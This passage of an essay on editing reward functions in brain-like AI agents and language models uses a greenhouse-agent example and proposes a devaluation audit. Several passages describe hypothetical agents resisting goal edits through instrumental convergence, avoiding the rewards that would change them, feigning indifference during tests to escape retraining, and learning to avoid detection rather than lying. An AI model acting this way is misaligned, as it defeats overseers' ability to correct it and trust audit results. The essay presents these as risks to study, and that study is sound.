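A devaluation experiment normally changes the value of one food, but editing a reward function can change every reward at once. This can disrupt behavior even when the best choice stays the same. Suppose one crop is worth 10 and another 8, and the programmers halve all rewards. The first crop is still better, at 5 against 4. But after harvesting it once, with a learning rate of 0.5, the agent lowers its estimate to 7.5, which is below its old estimate of 8 for the other crop. It will switch to the worse crop, then go back and forth until both estimates have come down.

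Hunger also comes and goes, whereas a code edit may be permanent or a later edit may reverse it. The agent cannot tell which from the rewards alone.

Programmers have tools that evolution lacked. They can correct the rewards in stored memories, replay millions of steps overnight, and restore an earlier copy if the result is bad. They might also try to find the value of tomatoes inside the network and change it by hand. Byrnes supports research of this kind but doubts it will be enough. Even if people could understand one entry in the world model through careful study, they would have to do the same for millions, and the agent would keep learning while they worked. A company that kept pausing its agent to inspect it might also lose out to a less careful competitor.

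### Would the agent accept the edit?

Byrnes uses two human examples to show that the answer depends on what the agent wants. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that preference reversed, but would mind very much if brain changes gradually ended a parent's love for their children.

The difference is that a parent cares about the children's future, and a parent who stopped loving them would look after them less well. A planning agent could reason similarly. If the greenhouse agent wants there to be many tomatoes next summer, it can predict that after the edit it will grow peppers instead. It judges that future by its present values, so it rates a plan to prevent the edit above a plan to allow it. It doesn't need an innate urge to preserve itself. Agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding changes to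 their goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

The argument doesn't apply to every agent. One that wants only to pick the tomato in front of it has nothing to gain from blocking an edit planned for tomorrow. Byrnes accepts that such agents are possible but expects companies to build more ambitious ones, because these would achieve little. An agent might also welcome an edit because it dislikes one of its own desires, as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Or it might want people to be able to correct it, which AI safety researchers call corrigibility, and so want to allow the edit.

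People rarely fight their own hunger, even though simple circuits produce it and the rest of the brain is far more sophisticated, and Millidge takes this as a sign that control from outside can be stable. But people can't rewrite their hypothalamus, so they may accept hunger partly because they lack the means to change it. Millidge mentions bulimia as a way some people get around the system, and expects that many would remove the circuits that limit pleasure if they could. Another participant in the discussion argued that adjustable goals help only as long as people stay in control of the agent.

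An agent could resist the edit without touching its code. Just as a person who refuses an addictive drug protects their present values by avoiding the experience that would change them, an agent that knew about the edit could leave the tomatoes for someone else to pick, so that it never received the disappointing reward. Byrnes also suggests that an agent might influence what it learns by choosing what to think about when a reward arrives. The agent would have time to do these things because an edit doesn't change its learned values immediately.

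Byrnes therefore expects a difficult transition during training. At first the agent is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values, but by the time it can interfere, it has to approve of them. Byrnes doesn't think it's realistic to prevent a highly intelligent agent from interfering if it wants to. Silver and Sutton's plan relies on user feedback to correct the reward function. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count might do best by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from changing its goals.

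These arguments are about a machine that nobody has built, and the LoCA experiments neither support nor weaken them. DreamerV2 kept going to the wrong target because it had learned badly. It had no model of its programmers, so it couldn't have been trying to stop them from changing its reward.

### Language models

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, gets much of its behavior from the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. This stage has no reward function to edit. Byrnes stresses that it turns observation directly into behavior, because a model that learns to expect a certain letter will also produce that letter.

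Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In one common form, the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's answers, and Silver and Sutton note that this let developers do without the value functions of classic reinforcement learning. Whatever the source of the reward, the finished model runs without it, like other policies trained with PPO. Editing the reward function therefore has no effect until someone resumes training. A user can change the model's behavior immediately with a new instruction, but this changes only its input, not what it learned from reward.

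In normal use, a language model with fixed weights is in something like an extinction test, because it acts on what it learned earlier and no reward updates it. A brain-like AI would keep learning as it worked, so an edit to its reward function could start to take effect at the next affected reward, without anyone deciding to retrain it. Its values could also drift without any edit.

How much retraining a language model needs may depend on what it can already do. In 2025 Byrnes attributed most of language models' abilities to text prediction, but noted that reinforcement learning's share was growing. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that text prediction makes a model capable of many behaviors and that reinforcement learning selects among them. The commenter added that the reward now often comes from a second language model, which interprets a written description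 of how the first should behave. If the commenter is right, developers could rewrite the description and retrain the model fairly quickly when it is already capable of the behavior they want.

### A devaluation test for an edited agent

Programmers could adapt the devaluation experiment to find out how much an edit to the reward function has changed the agent's behavior. Unlike experimenters who work with rats, they can copy the agent, so the edited agent and its control start out identical.

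With the greenhouse agent, an audit could go as follows:

1. Train the agent to grow two crops that both earn reward, and copy it.
2. In one copy, edit the reward for tomatoes to 0. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Let both copies pick ripe tomatoes and peppers in a separate room, where they can't grow anything.
4. Switch off learning, return both copies to the greenhouse, withhold all rewards, and measure how much work each does on each crop.
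5. Offer both copies ripe tomatoes to check that the edited one no longer picks them.

If the edited copy neglects only its tomatoes, a general loss of activity can't explain the change. The programmers could then vary the third step to see which parts of the agent still reflect the old reward.

| Before learning stops, the edited copy | If it then stops growing tomatoes | If it keeps growing tomatoes |
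|---|---|---|
| Gets no new experience | Its decisions use the edited code directly | Its decisions use learned values or habits |
| Picks ripe tomatoes elsewhere | The new estimate has reached its plans for growing them | Seedlings keep their old value, or a habit persists |
| Picks ripe tomatoes elsewhere, then replays past seasons | Replay has probably corrected the earlier steps | Replay was too short or used old rewards, or a habit persists |
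| Grows tomatoes for several unrewarded seasons | Ordinary practice is enough | A habit persists, or the agent isn't learning from the new reward |

Limiting how far ahead the agent can plan would make the test stricter, just as time pressure reveals old responses in people. Testing the agent in a second greenhouse with a different layout would show whether the change holds elsewhere. Rats that press out of habit in one box can become goal-directed in another, and an agent might do the opposite, adjusting only in the place where it was retrained.

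A pass would show that the agent had stopped working for tomatoes under the test conditions, but not what it had learned to want instead. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Programmers can only penalize the lies they detect, so both penalties produce the same rewards in training. An agent that had learned to avoid lying and one that had learned to avoid detection would both pass any test in which the examiners caught every lie.

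Even if the agent passed the test with tomatoes, we would also know little about rewards that the audit left out. The most important of these may be impossible to test in the same way, since nobody would want an agent to learn that escaping is now penalized by actually escaping.

Unlike a rat, a capable agent might know that it is in an experiment. If it still wanted tomatoes and expected that failing the test would lead to more retraining, it could ignore them until the test was over. The programmers would see the same result as from an agent that had lost interest. They could make the test harder to recognize or look for signs of the old desire inside the network, but neither method is certain to work.

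An audit result could also go out of date, even if the agent passed honestly. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind. As it fits its old values to its new view of the world, it stops valuing human lives above rocks, though its reward code hasn't changed since it passed. Programmers would have to repeat the audit as the agent learned, and each audit would give it another chance to learn to recognize one.
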